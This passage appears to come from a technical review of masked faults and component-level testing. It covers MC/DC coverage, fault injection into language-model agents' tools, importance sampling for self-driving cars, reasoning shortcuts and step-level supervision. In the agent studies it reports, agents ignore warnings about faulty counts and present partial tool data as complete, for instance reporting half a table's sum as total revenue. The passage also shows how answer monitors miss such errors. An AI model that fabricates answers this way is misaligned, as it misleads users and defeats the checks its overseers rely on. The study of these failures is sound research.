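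The *harness*, the code that runs the agent's tool calls, sends the two extra queries itself. Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on counting tasks with six kinds of fault that recurred on every call. They varied what happened to a count that failed the check:

| Treatment of a failed count | Wrong answers, with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers, without a fault |
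|---|---|---|---|
| no check | 74.0% | 32% and 87% | 84.9% |
| agent receives a warning | 70.1% | 19% and 87% | 86.3% |
| warning, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% | 83.5% |
| harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% and 3.7% | 84.9% |

The warning lowered the agents' stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but they usually gave the count anyway. A check that finds a fault is therefore of little use if the agent can ignore it. On three versions of GPT-5.6, withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

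The agents mostly avoided wrong answers by giving no answer. With a fault present, the seven models' correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some faults satisfy the invariant, so the check misses them. When an API matched word stems instead of whole words, for example, the check raised no alarm in any of 36 tasks, although 32 of the counts were wrong. Across six new kinds of fault, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The check can also reject a correct API, for instance if some samples belong to neither group because their tissue was not recorded.

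A simpler check worked as well as the full set in one realistic test, where agents used nine real APIs with documentation that contained one wrong filter name. The full set of checks reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, and rejecting every filter name that was not on the API's published list reduced them to 21.0%.

In these experiments, the wrong count usually became the agent's answer, so the fault was not masked. The same check would also catch a masked fault. For example, if the question is whether the catalogue has more than 20 human liver samples, counts of 30 and 120 both give "yes", but the invariant still exposes the ignored filter.

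### Choosing inputs on which the part matters

Engineers who test computer chips can rarely look at every wire inside, so they search for inputs that carry a fault's effect to the output. Take a circuit that computes "(A and B) or C", in which the wire carrying "A and B" is stuck at 0. The tester has to set A and B to 1, because with any other values the wire should be 0 even without the fault. C has to be 0, because otherwise the output would be 1 whatever the wire carries. Only one of the eight possible inputs meets both conditions. This method is called *path sensitisation*, and software can search for a suitable input for each possible fault. On a large circuit the search may take too long, and if a circuit has redundant parts, there may be no such input.

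The aviation standard DO-178B applies a similar idea to the decisions in a program. It requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) for the most critical aircraft software, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

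For the decision "A or B", a test with both conditions true and another with both false would not expose a faulty program that computes "A and B" or just A. MC/DC requires three tests: only A true, only B true, and neither true. In general, it requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing all 69 billion combinations would take 22 years at 100 tests per second.

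Hayhurst and colleagues warn that the result depends on how the programmer has written the decision. Suppose one line of a program sets "hazard" to "pedestrian or obstacle", and the next sets "brake" to "hazard and moving". Three tests are enough to cover each line separately:

- a pedestrian, no obstacle, and the car is stationary
- an obstacle, no pedestrian, and the car is moving
- neither, and the car is moving

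A program that ignores pedestrians would give the right value for "brake" in all three tests, because the only pedestrian appears when the car is stationary. If the programmer had written the decision in one line, MC/DC would have required a fourth test, with a pedestrian in front of a moving car.

#### Evidence from a satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, applied the method to about 6,000 lines of software that controlled the orientation of the HETE-2 satellite. They first tested the software against its specification and then added tests until they reached MC/DC.

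The satellite turns differently when its four solar paddles are deployed than when they are folded, so the software used different data for each state. Originally, a variable was 1 if the paddles were deployed. The programmers later gave each paddle its own bit, so the value for four deployed paddles became 15, but part of the code still checked for 1. It therefore kept using the data for folded paddles after they had deployed. The two sets of data were so similar that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally, and the first round of tests did not reveal the error. The coverage analysis revealed it because no test could make the check for 1 true.

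This is a good example of a masked fault, but it is weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular. The faulty decision had only one condition, so a less demanding rule, that every decision must come out true at least once and false at least once during testing, would also have exposed it. Dupuy and Leveson found one error that only MC/DC revealed, but it would have done no damage. The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time, and it might take more on other software, since only 11% of the decisions in this program had several conditions.

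MC/DC also covers only decisions that exist in the code. It cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot, and it covers little of a neural network's decision-making, which is not written as conditions.

#### A pair of scenes for the running example

A tester can apply the same principle to a learned component by comparing two inputs that differ in one factor. For the pedestrian detector, the first scene could be an empty road at night with no traffic light and no vehicle ahead, and a pedestrian in the car's path. The second is the same scene without the pedestrian. The table compares this pair with one in which there is also a red light:

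| Pedestrian | Red light | Working detector | Detector that misses the pedestrian | Detector that always reports one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | stops | drives on | stops |
| no | no | drives on | drives on | stops |
| yes | yes | stops | stops | stops |
| no | yes | stops | stops | stops |

A tester can tell all three detectors apart from the car's action alone by running two scenes, one with a pedestrian and one without, as long as neither has a red light. Adding the red light makes all three look the same. The test needs the scene without a pedestrian, which is easy to leave out, because a car that brakes for every shadow would pass if the tester used only the scene with one.

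As with single scenes, the tester needs about 150 varied pairs to be reasonably sure of seeing a miss. The method also works only if the tester knows the other cues. If the simulator draws a faint shadow with every pedestrian, the car may be stopping for the shadow.

A tester checking whether an agent looks up last year's trade figures instead of this year's should ask which country exports the most of a product whose top exporter has changed since last year. An agent using the old figures will then name the wrong country.

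### Replacing a result with the correct one

A tester can also give a component the correct input instead of the one it normally receives. This would expose the planner that learned to compensate for distances that were 10% too short, because it would brake too late.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of substitution to a system that captions images. The first component detects objects and activities in the image and outputs a list of words. A language model, without access to the image, turns the words into up to 500 possible captions. A third component ranks the captions and chooses one. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 images, ran the rest of the system with the corrections, and had people rate the final captions.

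| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| none | 57.8% |
| word detector | 68.0% |
| language model | 59.3% |
| ranking | 73.6% |
| all three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the ranking helped more. This comparison favours the ranking component, though, because it comes last. People who choose the best caption from a list do the system's final task, whereas a corrected word list still has to pass through two imperfect components.

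Some corrections made captions worse. One image showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the language model produced a caption about a person instead, because it gave a low probability to a bear with glasses. Correcting only the activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, but correcting both gave 68.0%. Both drops are small and may be partly due to chance, but the individual images show that a correct intermediate result can lead to a worse output.

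#### What this implies for blame

It can be hard to say which component caused a bad caption. In one case, the caption mentioned a blender that was not in the image. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranking component had chosen that sentence. Any of the three could have prevented the error.

Correcting one component at a time does not always show which components are at fault either. If a caption becomes good only when people correct both the detector and the language model, each correction alone changes nothing, so both components seem harmless. If either correction is enough, both seem to be the cause. A tester has to try combinations of corrections to discover this, and the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Three components have eight combinations, five of which are in the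 table above, and ten components have 1,024.

Averages can hide these interactions. In Nushi and colleagues' results, the gains from correcting each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained from correcting all three together. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the components hardly affect each other.

It helps to record whether a component's result was wrong and whether correcting it improves the system's output, as with detection errors and driving plans.

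### Inserting faults on purpose

Fault injection can show whether a set of tests would notice a defect. Suppose an engineer disables the pedestrian detector completely and runs the car through 1,000 random scenes. The car fails only if there is a pedestrian and no other cue to stop, which happens in 1 of 10,000 scenes. The chance that it completes the test without a failure is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 90\%$$

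A test that a blind car passes nine times out of ten is no evidence that the detector works.

#### Loud and quiet faults in an agent's tools

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of language-model agents. The 24 tasks involved simulated services such as a file system, travel booking and share trading. Six models, three of them trained to reason at length before acting, completed 1,920 trials. Each faulty trial had one of four faults:

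- The tool reports a timeout.
- The tool is no longer available.
- The tool rejects a parameter as if someone had renamed it.
- The tool returns a wrong value in the right format, for example a number that is 20 to 60% off or a list with an item missing.

The first three are "loud" because the agent receives an error message, while the wrong value is "quiet". Each fault happened once, and later calls worked normally. Kraishan counted off about half as many steps as the task had user messages, then planned the fault for the next suitable call. Agents often make several calls per message, so this was earlier in the task than "half" suggests. The median was step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls.

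| Fault | Trials in which it occurred | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| timeout | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| renamed parameter | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| wrong value | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults but only 58.8% of the quiet ones. Even the lower figure may be too high, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. Telling two of the models in the prompt to check every result made no clear difference.

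The last column needs a similar comparison. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so 60.4% after a wrong value is only slightly lower. But this does not mean that the agents recovered. The fault changed only what the tool returned, and the measure covers only the state of the simulated services. An agent that read a wrong share price and reported it to the user could still leave everything in the right state. The test therefore checks only the output, and it omits the part that the agent reports to the user. The final state is also poor evidence that an agent noticed a fault, since a later step may have repaired the damage, as in Bu and colleagues' pipelines.

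#### Why some faults never happen

Removing a tool or renaming one of its parameters affects an agent only if it calls that tool after the moment planned for the fault. Kraishan chose tools from each task's reference solution, but the agents often took another route or had already made the call. More than a quarter of these faults therefore never occurred.

Kraishan excluded those trials. Keeping them would make the agents look more robust than they are. With a missing tool, 39.9% of the affected trials reached the usual end state. If the unaffected trials did so at the fault-free rate of 63.3%, the combined figure would be

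$$0.71 \times 39.9\% + 0.29 \times 63.3\% \approx 47\%$$

Excluding trials in which the agent chose not to use the tool also has a drawback, because the remaining trials may differ from the excluded ones.

A fault can also occur without changing anything. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents with real files, databases and a local web server. One of their faults was meant to shorten a tool's reply, but it left the reply unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the reply had only one row. In Voas's model, the fault executed but did not infect the state. Kaynar and colleagues kept these runs in their results, so incomplete data may have a larger effect than they report.

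Even so, shortened replies led to invented or wrong answers in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. In one run, the tool returned half of a table, and the agent reported the sum of those rows, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. In 91% of the 609 runs with incomplete or malformed replies, agents repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues interpret this as accepting the data, though the 91% includes runs in which the agent repeated the call once.

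To test whether the content of the tool's reply affected the agents' answers, the researchers changed only the reply. Agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty reply and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. An agent that handles error messages well may therefore still be unsafe when it receives plausible but incomplete data.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that checked, among other things, whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' replies or followed from them. It reduced wrong and unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for shortened replies. If an agent receives half a table and adds it up, the sum follows from the reply, so it passes this check. Detecting the missing half requires other information, such as the number of rows the table should have.

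### Making dangerous cases common

*Importance sampling* makes it possible to estimate how often the car will fail in ordinary driving from tests with an unrealistic share of dangerous scenes. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts in proportion to p(x)/q(x):

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

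Here n is the number of scenes, and f is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. If dangerous scenes are 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, each failure in them counts a thousandth as much.

In the running example, 1 in 10,000 ordinary scenes has a pedestrian and no other cue to stop. A tester simulates 10,000 scenes and makes half of them of this kind, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The detector misses 2% of the 5,000 pedestrians, which gives about 100 failures and an estimate of

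$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000002$$

This is the correct failure rate of 2 in a million. Random scenes would take about 50 million tests to produce 100 failures, so the method is 5,000 times as fast.

The estimate depends on knowing how common the dangerous scenes are. If they make up 3 in 10,000 scenes instead of 1, the true failure rate is three times the estimate. The method also works badly for failures that the tester did not expect. The other 5,000 scenes in the test each have a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate from 2 to about 200 in a million. If the car fails in none of them, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 600 in a million for such scenes. The estimate of 2 in a million is trustworthy only if the tester has a good reason to believe that the car cannot fail in these other scenes.

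Reweighting can also transfer results from one mix of inputs to another. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of a model that predicts whether taxi passengers will tip well. It was right for 80% of rides in one neighbourhood and 50% in another. If 100 new rides come from the first and 500 from the second, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 500}{600} = 55\%$$

This assumes that accuracy within each neighbourhood has stayed the same. In a recession, people might tip less everywhere, which would make the estimate wrong.

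#### Searching for failures

If the tester does not know which scenes are dangerous, a program can search for them. In *adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or another aircraft's movements. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely failures. The method produces a collection of scenarios but does not estimate the system's failure rate.

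In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) taught the simulated drivers around a self-driving car when to make a risky manoeuvre, and reweighted the results. They reported that this made evaluating the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Such speed-ups usually target collisions, so they don't expose a fault that the rest of the car masks. To find that fault, the tester should reward the search whenever it makes the detector miss a pedestrian, whether or not the car hits anyone.

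### Faults in the tests themselves

A check on an intermediate result needs a specification, and the specification can be wrong, as Uber's rule for pedestrians away from a crosswalk was. The specification can also be too strict. An agent can reach a correct total by adding monthly figures or by looking up the annual figure, so a test that requires the monthly figures would reject valid work. Specifying what must be true of a result is better than specifying the steps that must produce it.

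Simulated scenes can be easier or harder for a detector than real ones. A detector may recognise computer-generated pedestrians better than real ones because the generated ones all have sharp outlines, or worse because it was never trained on them. Before relying on a simulated miss rate, a team can measure the detector's miss rate on a few hundred real scenes and on simulated copies of them. If the two rates differ, importance-sampling estimates made in the simulator will also differ from the real miss rate.

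Language models that judge other models need similar checks. Two model judges in Kaynar and colleagues' study chose the same category for an agent's behaviour in only 67% of runs, but they agreed in 94% when they compared the final answer with a known correct one. When faults are rare, most of a judge's alarms can also be false. Dip and colleagues' judge, which had access to the results of the extra queries, flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without. If 1% of runs had a fault, 10,000 runs would produce about 82 correct alarms and 1,376 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 18 would be correct.

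Injected faults may also differ from real ones. Kraishan changed numbers by at least 20%, but last year's trade figure may differ from this year's by only 3%, which an agent is less likely to notice. Whether a fault persists also matters. Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice helped with one-time faults but left 74.4% of answers wrong when the fault recurred. A tester who injects only one-time faults might therefore conclude that repeating calls is enough. Reports of real incidents are a good source of faults to inject, although they leave out those nobody has noticed.

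### A test plan for a detector and a planner

The methods work best together, because each covers a gap in another. For a car with a pedestrian detector and a planner, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the correct results.** Decide which people the detector must report, at what distance and with what accuracy, and how the planner should respond. Someone other than the detector's developers should review the definition for missing cases, such as a person lying on the road.
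2. **Test the detector alone.** Use labelled pedestrians in varied conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 without a miss.
3. **Test the planner with true positions.** This exposes a planner that has learned to compensate for the detector's errors.
4. **Run both in paired scenes.** Use scenes with and without a pedestrian, and remove every other reason to stop. Log the detector's result as well as the car's action.
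5. **Inject faults.** Delete pedestrians from the detector's output in scenes with no other cue, and confirm in the log that the deletion took place. If the car still stops, check whether the planner uses that output at all. If the car drives on and the tests still pass, the tests are inadequate.
6. **Estimate the failure rate.** Simulate dangerous scenes more often than they occur, reweight the results, and compare a sample with real driving. Also run ordinary random scenes to look for failures that nobody expected.

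The log from step 4 has four possible combinations:

| Detector's result | Car's action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | try different conditions |
| wrong | right | record a masked fault and find out what compensated for it |
| right | wrong | examine the planner and how it receives the detector's result |
| wrong | wrong | rerun the scene with the correct result |

If the car acts correctly in the rerun, the detector's error was enough to cause the failure. If it still fails, the planner has a fault as well, which the team would have missed by repairing only the detector. After changing either component, the team should repeat steps 2 to 5, because the other may have depended on the old behaviour.

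## What training data makes the parts right as well as the whole?

Retraining a faulty component on the same data may reproduce the fault. Developers can avoid this by choosing training examples that only correct components can fit, or by labelling the intermediate results. If a system has named concepts and fixed rules, developers can check before training whether labels for the final output are enough to rule out faulty components.

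### Do the labels determine the concepts?

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this question as a constraint problem. The unknowns are the network's readings of each kind of picture, and every labelled example restricts them. A solver excludes the intended solution and searches for another. Any solution it finds is a reasoning shortcut, because a network could learn it and still get every label right.

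In their first example, a network reads pictures of the digits 0 to 3, and a rule adds the readings. The training data consists of a 0 and a 3 with the label 3, and a 1 and a 2 with the same label. If the network gives each digit a different reading, eight solutions fit:

| Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Still fits if the 1 has a label | Still fits if the 1 and the 0 have labels |
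|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | no | no |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

The first row is the intended reading. Telling the network what the 1 is leaves two solutions, and telling it what the 0 is as well leaves one. (The paper's introduction gives four solutions after the first label, but its appendix and the table above give two.)

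Takemura and colleagues automate this repair. Their algorithm finds a shortcut, picks a concept on which the shortcut differs from the intended reading, adds a label for that concept and searches again. Every round removes at least one shortcut, but the algorithm may use more labels than necessary.

#### How many labels are enough?

A label can have only as many values as there are concepts, so it can divide the remaining solutions into at most that many groups. With k shortcuts and r concepts, identifying the intended reading therefore takes at least

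$$\lceil \log_r(k+1) \rceil$$

labels. In the example, this is log₄ 8 = 1.5, rounded up to 2. With ten digits, six labels could in principle single out one of a million solutions.

The number of labels grows this slowly only if each label divides the remaining solutions fairly evenly. Suppose 20 concepts form ten pairs, and the training data does not determine which member of a pair is which. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 solutions, and the formula gives a minimum of three labels. But each label settles only one pair, so the team needs ten. In the worst case, it needs a label for every concept on which the solutions differ.

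#### Why the check can be hard

A quick test is to swap two concepts and check whether all the labels still fit. This would expose the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, but it can miss other shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three readings, where each must be one more than the last and 0 follows 2. Misreading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 still satisfies this rule, but swapping any two values breaks it, so the test misses the shortcut.

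The full check is *coNP-complete*. A shortcut is quick to verify once the solver has found it, but proving that there is none may require ruling out every alternative, and no known method always does this quickly. For 21 concepts, there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways to assign readings so that no two concepts share one.

The solver nevertheless took less than a second on each of eight tasks from *rsbench*, partly because it stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts. One or two labels repaired each of the four tasks with handwritten digits. On the real driving images, the algorithm had to label all 21 concepts. On computer-generated driving scenes, it found no repair in 100 rounds. This is puzzling because labels for all 21 concepts should leave only the intended reading. Takemura and colleagues used a few synthetic examples for the driving tasks instead of the full training data, so a real team might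 need fewer labels.

The check also assumes that a network classifies every picture of a given digit the same way. A real network may learn to classify the labelled 4 correctly and still misclassify a sloppier 4.

### Five remedies and their costs

If the check finds shortcuts, a team has several options:

| Remedy | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| labels for some concepts | annotating many images | the other concepts may stay wrong |
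| a further task with the same concepts | final labels for that task | it must tell the confused concepts apart |
| examples that separate cues | finding or staging unusual cases | no help if the rule treats two concepts alike |
| one labelled prototype per concept | a few labels | images of a concept must resemble each other |
| several networks that may disagree | more training | shows the ambiguity but does not resolve it |

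#### Further tasks and better-chosen examples

The choice of a further task matters a great deal. For the network that learned from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, Marconato and colleagues consider adding a second label to each example:

| Labels for each pair of digits | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| sum and difference (first minus second) | 1 |

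The last row is not in their overview. The overview recommends the product and claims that only the intended reading then fits, but a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum (9) and the product (20) right. The difference works because it depends on the order of the digits.

Developers can add the ambulance rule as another task for the self-driving car. If they train one concept network on both rules, the number of relabellings that fit falls from 27 to 4. One of these is correct, and the other three are shortcuts that never miss a pedestrian. They only confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which makes no difference under either rule.

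Other faults arise because two cues always occur together in the data. A module that finds only red cups will fail once some training questions ask about blue cups. More examples can't correct a swap of pedestrians and red lights under the original stop rule, but an additional rule might. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that red and green lights are never on together. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would break this rule whenever a pedestrian stood near a green light.

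#### A few labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, label as little as one image per concept. Their network turns every image into a point, and the *prototype* of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled images. The probability that a new image shows concept c depends on the distance from its point z to each prototype:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert z - m_j\rVert^2}}$$

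where $m_c$ is the prototype of c. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype of a 4 and 3 from that of a 9, and there are no other concepts, the network gives a probability of 88% to the 4. During training, it must fit the final labels while keeping the labelled images near their own prototypes.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) also uses one labelled image per concept. For each training example, the system collects concept combinations that fit the final label and favours those that match the prototypes better. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses no concept labels and instead adds soft rules, which make some combinations less probable without excluding them.

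| Task | Remedy | Measure | Concepts before | Concepts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit sums, both even or both odd | prototypes (Andolfi and Giunchiglia) | accuracy | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| digit sums, both even or both odd | prototypes (Galván-López and colleagues) | accuracy | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 4 × 4 sudoku with handwritten digits | prototypes (Galván-López and colleagues) | accuracy | 0.32 | 0.99 |
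| patterns of coloured shapes | prototypes (Andolfi and Giunchiglia) | accuracy | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| real driving images, 21 concepts | prototypes from 126 labelled images (Andolfi and Giunchiglia) | F1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| digit sums, all pairs | soft rules (Song and Hoehndorf) | F1 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| real driving images, six concepts | soft rules (Song and Hoehndorf) | F1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Prototypes worked very well on digits and shapes, but the digits result may be optimistic. Galván-López and colleagues ran the same type of prototype system on the same task, and it averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some training runs still learned shortcuts.

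The labels probably explain much of the improvement. Before the main training, Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained ordinary networks on the labelled images and altered copies of them. These networks reached 0.91 on the shapes, almost as high as with prototypes, but only 0.52 on the digits.

Labelling only some of the concepts was much less effective. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and 9 in the training data but no other digits, three systems had concept F1 scores between 0.01 and 0.22. On the shapes, leaving one concept without a prototype image lowered the score of their DeepProbLog version from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving two concepts without one lowered it to 0.42.

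None of the remedies worked well on real driving images. The increase from 0.08 to 0.16 is about half the variation between training runs. Missing labels are only part of the problem, since Song and Hoehndorf's network scored 0.46 on the six driving concepts even with labels for all of them. On the digit sums, by contrast, full concept labels raised the concept score from 0.21 to 0.99, while the accuracy of the sums rose only from 0.985 to 0.989.

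#### Networks that disagree

A team that cannot afford concept labels can train several networks that all fit the final labels. If one network reports a pedestrian and another reports a red light in the same image, averaging their answers shows that the training data does not determine the concept. Marconato and colleagues note that agreement among the networks is less conclusive, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

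Song and Hoehndorf's comparison includes a method of this kind called BEARS. On the six driving concepts, using three networks instead of one reduced the *calibration error*, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.33 to 0.18. But the concept predictions did not improve. Their F1 score was 0.29 with three networks and 0.33 with one. On a small logic task, the calibration error rose slightly. The method is therefore most useful for deciding which images a person should label.

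### Labelling the steps of a language model

People can mark each written step of a language model's solution as right or wrong. Researchers call this *process supervision*, and call feedback on only the final answer *outcome supervision*.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of outcome and process supervision. Outcome supervision led to about as many correct answers as process supervision and needed fewer labels. Correct steps, however, required process supervision or a *reward model* (a model trained to score solutions) that imitated it. In the best system, 3.4% of solutions with the right answer had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier result.

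*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares reward models by how well they choose the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Those trained with process supervision did better at every amount of training data tested. The labels in this comparison came from a larger reward model rather than from people.

The same experiment shows how masked errors can spoil training data. The researchers tried two kinds of outcome label, one recording only whether the final answer was right and the other recording the larger model's verdict on the solution. The larger model's verdicts worked noticeably better, because solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning also pass an answer check. The researchers caution that such solutions may be unusually common in the problem set they used.

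#### Step scores without step labels

Developers can also calculate step scores from final answers. They let a model finish a solution many times from the end of a step and count how often the answer is right. Suppose one step lowers the success rate from 60% to 30%, while another raises it from 10% to 30%. If the score is the success rate after the step, both steps get 30%. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the change in the success rate, here −30 and +20 points, is a suitable reward, whereas the rate itself can lead to worse results.

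These scores miss masked errors, though. If the model usually corrects a wrong step later, the success rate hardly changes, so the step's score is close to zero.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks when a model that earns rewards only for predicting outcomes must also learn to judge steps. Let R be the material the model judges, Z its written assessment, Y the correctness of each step and D the correctness of the outcome. In simplified form, the argument is

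$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H(D \mid R,Z) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the assessment contains about the steps. The three terms on the right measure how uncertain the outcome is before the assessment, after it, and once the correctness of every step is known. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the other two terms are zero, the assessment must contain at least one bit about the steps. One bit is enough to distinguish a flawed solution from a sound one, but not to identify which of ten steps is flawed.

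The guarantee weakens if the model can guess the outcome from superficial features of the material, which makes the first term small, or if solutions with wrong steps often succeed, which makes the last term large. Outcome rewards are therefore least reliable for teaching correct steps when masking is common.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Jia and colleagues also prove that outcome supervision need not require vastly more examples than process supervision. In their model, the training data records every situation and action in a multi-step task, but only the total reward. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the totals. For example, suppose steps A and B together earn 2 points, A and C earn 1, and B and C earn 1. Then A and B must earn 1 point each, and C must earn none.

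With N examples of H steps each, the error in the estimated value of any strategy is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C measures how much more often the strategy meets any situation and action than the data does. If the number of steps doubles and the other quantities stay the same, eight times as many examples are enough to keep the same bound.

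Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They prove that some tasks are practically impossible to learn from final outputs alone but become learnable when the training data includes intermediate results. One such task is determining whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones.

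Suppose there are 100 bits. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so little more than 100 examples contain enough information to identify the right subset. But a guess that is wrong about a single bit gives the right answer only half the time, no better than chance, so a network that learns by small adjustments gets almost no sign that it is getting closer. If the data also shows the running result after each bit, the task is easy, because a bit that is 1 changes the result only if it belongs to the subset.

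Both theorems can be true because they make different assumptions:

- **Examples or computation.** Jia and colleagues count the examples a learner needs and assume that it can find the best-fitting rewards. In the task with the hidden subset, there are enough examples, but gradual training cannot make use of them.
- **Visible or hidden steps.** The learner in Jia and colleagues' model sees every step and lacks only its score. Without intermediate supervision, the learner in the other theorem never sees the intermediate results at all.
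- **A sum or a final verdict.** Jia and colleagues assume that the total adds up the rewards for the steps. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a masked error costs nothing, so no number of totals will reveal it.

Jia and colleagues' theorem also concerns the total reward a strategy earns, not whether the learner scores each step correctly. If step B always follows step A, a total of 2 could mean that each step earned 1 point or that A earned both. Either split gives the same total, but someone who wants to reuse B needs to know which is correct.

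For a language model, a "situation" is usually the whole text so far, so C can be enormous. If a new strategy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 particular steps, C is 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound alone therefore isn't enough to show that a language model needs few examples. Step labels have the same difficulty, so it isn't a reason to prefer or avoid them.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that for solutions with n steps, outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. Jia and colleagues' result is consistent with this gap, since it rules out only a gap that grows much faster with n.

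### What can go wrong with step labels?

The most common objection to step labels is their cost. By the formula in *The Deterministic Horizon*, 1,000 solutions of 20 steps with step labels are as useful as about 6,700 solutions with outcome labels. But they need 20,000 labels, about three times as many as the 6,700 outcome labels. In mathematics, where a computer can often check the final answer at almost no cost, step labels are not worth the extra expense if only the answer matters. They seem more worthwhile if each run is expensive, as with a robot, or if someone will use the intermediate results. Existing AI models could provide cheaper labels, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models get even basic concepts wrong.

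Another objection is that people may prescribe the wrong steps. In the experiment on dashcam images, adding concept labels slightly lowered the score for actions. A language model may also find a valid proof that differs from the one its developers expected, so graders should check whether each step is true and useful rather than whether it matches a reference solution.

Rules about intermediate results carry a similar risk. The rule that red and green lights never appear together is false at a junction with separate signals for turning. A network strictly constrained by this rule cannot output both lights even when both are lit. If the rule is soft, strong evidence can override it, but soft rules can also mislead. When Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, their system used the shortcut more often as they increased the rule's weight.

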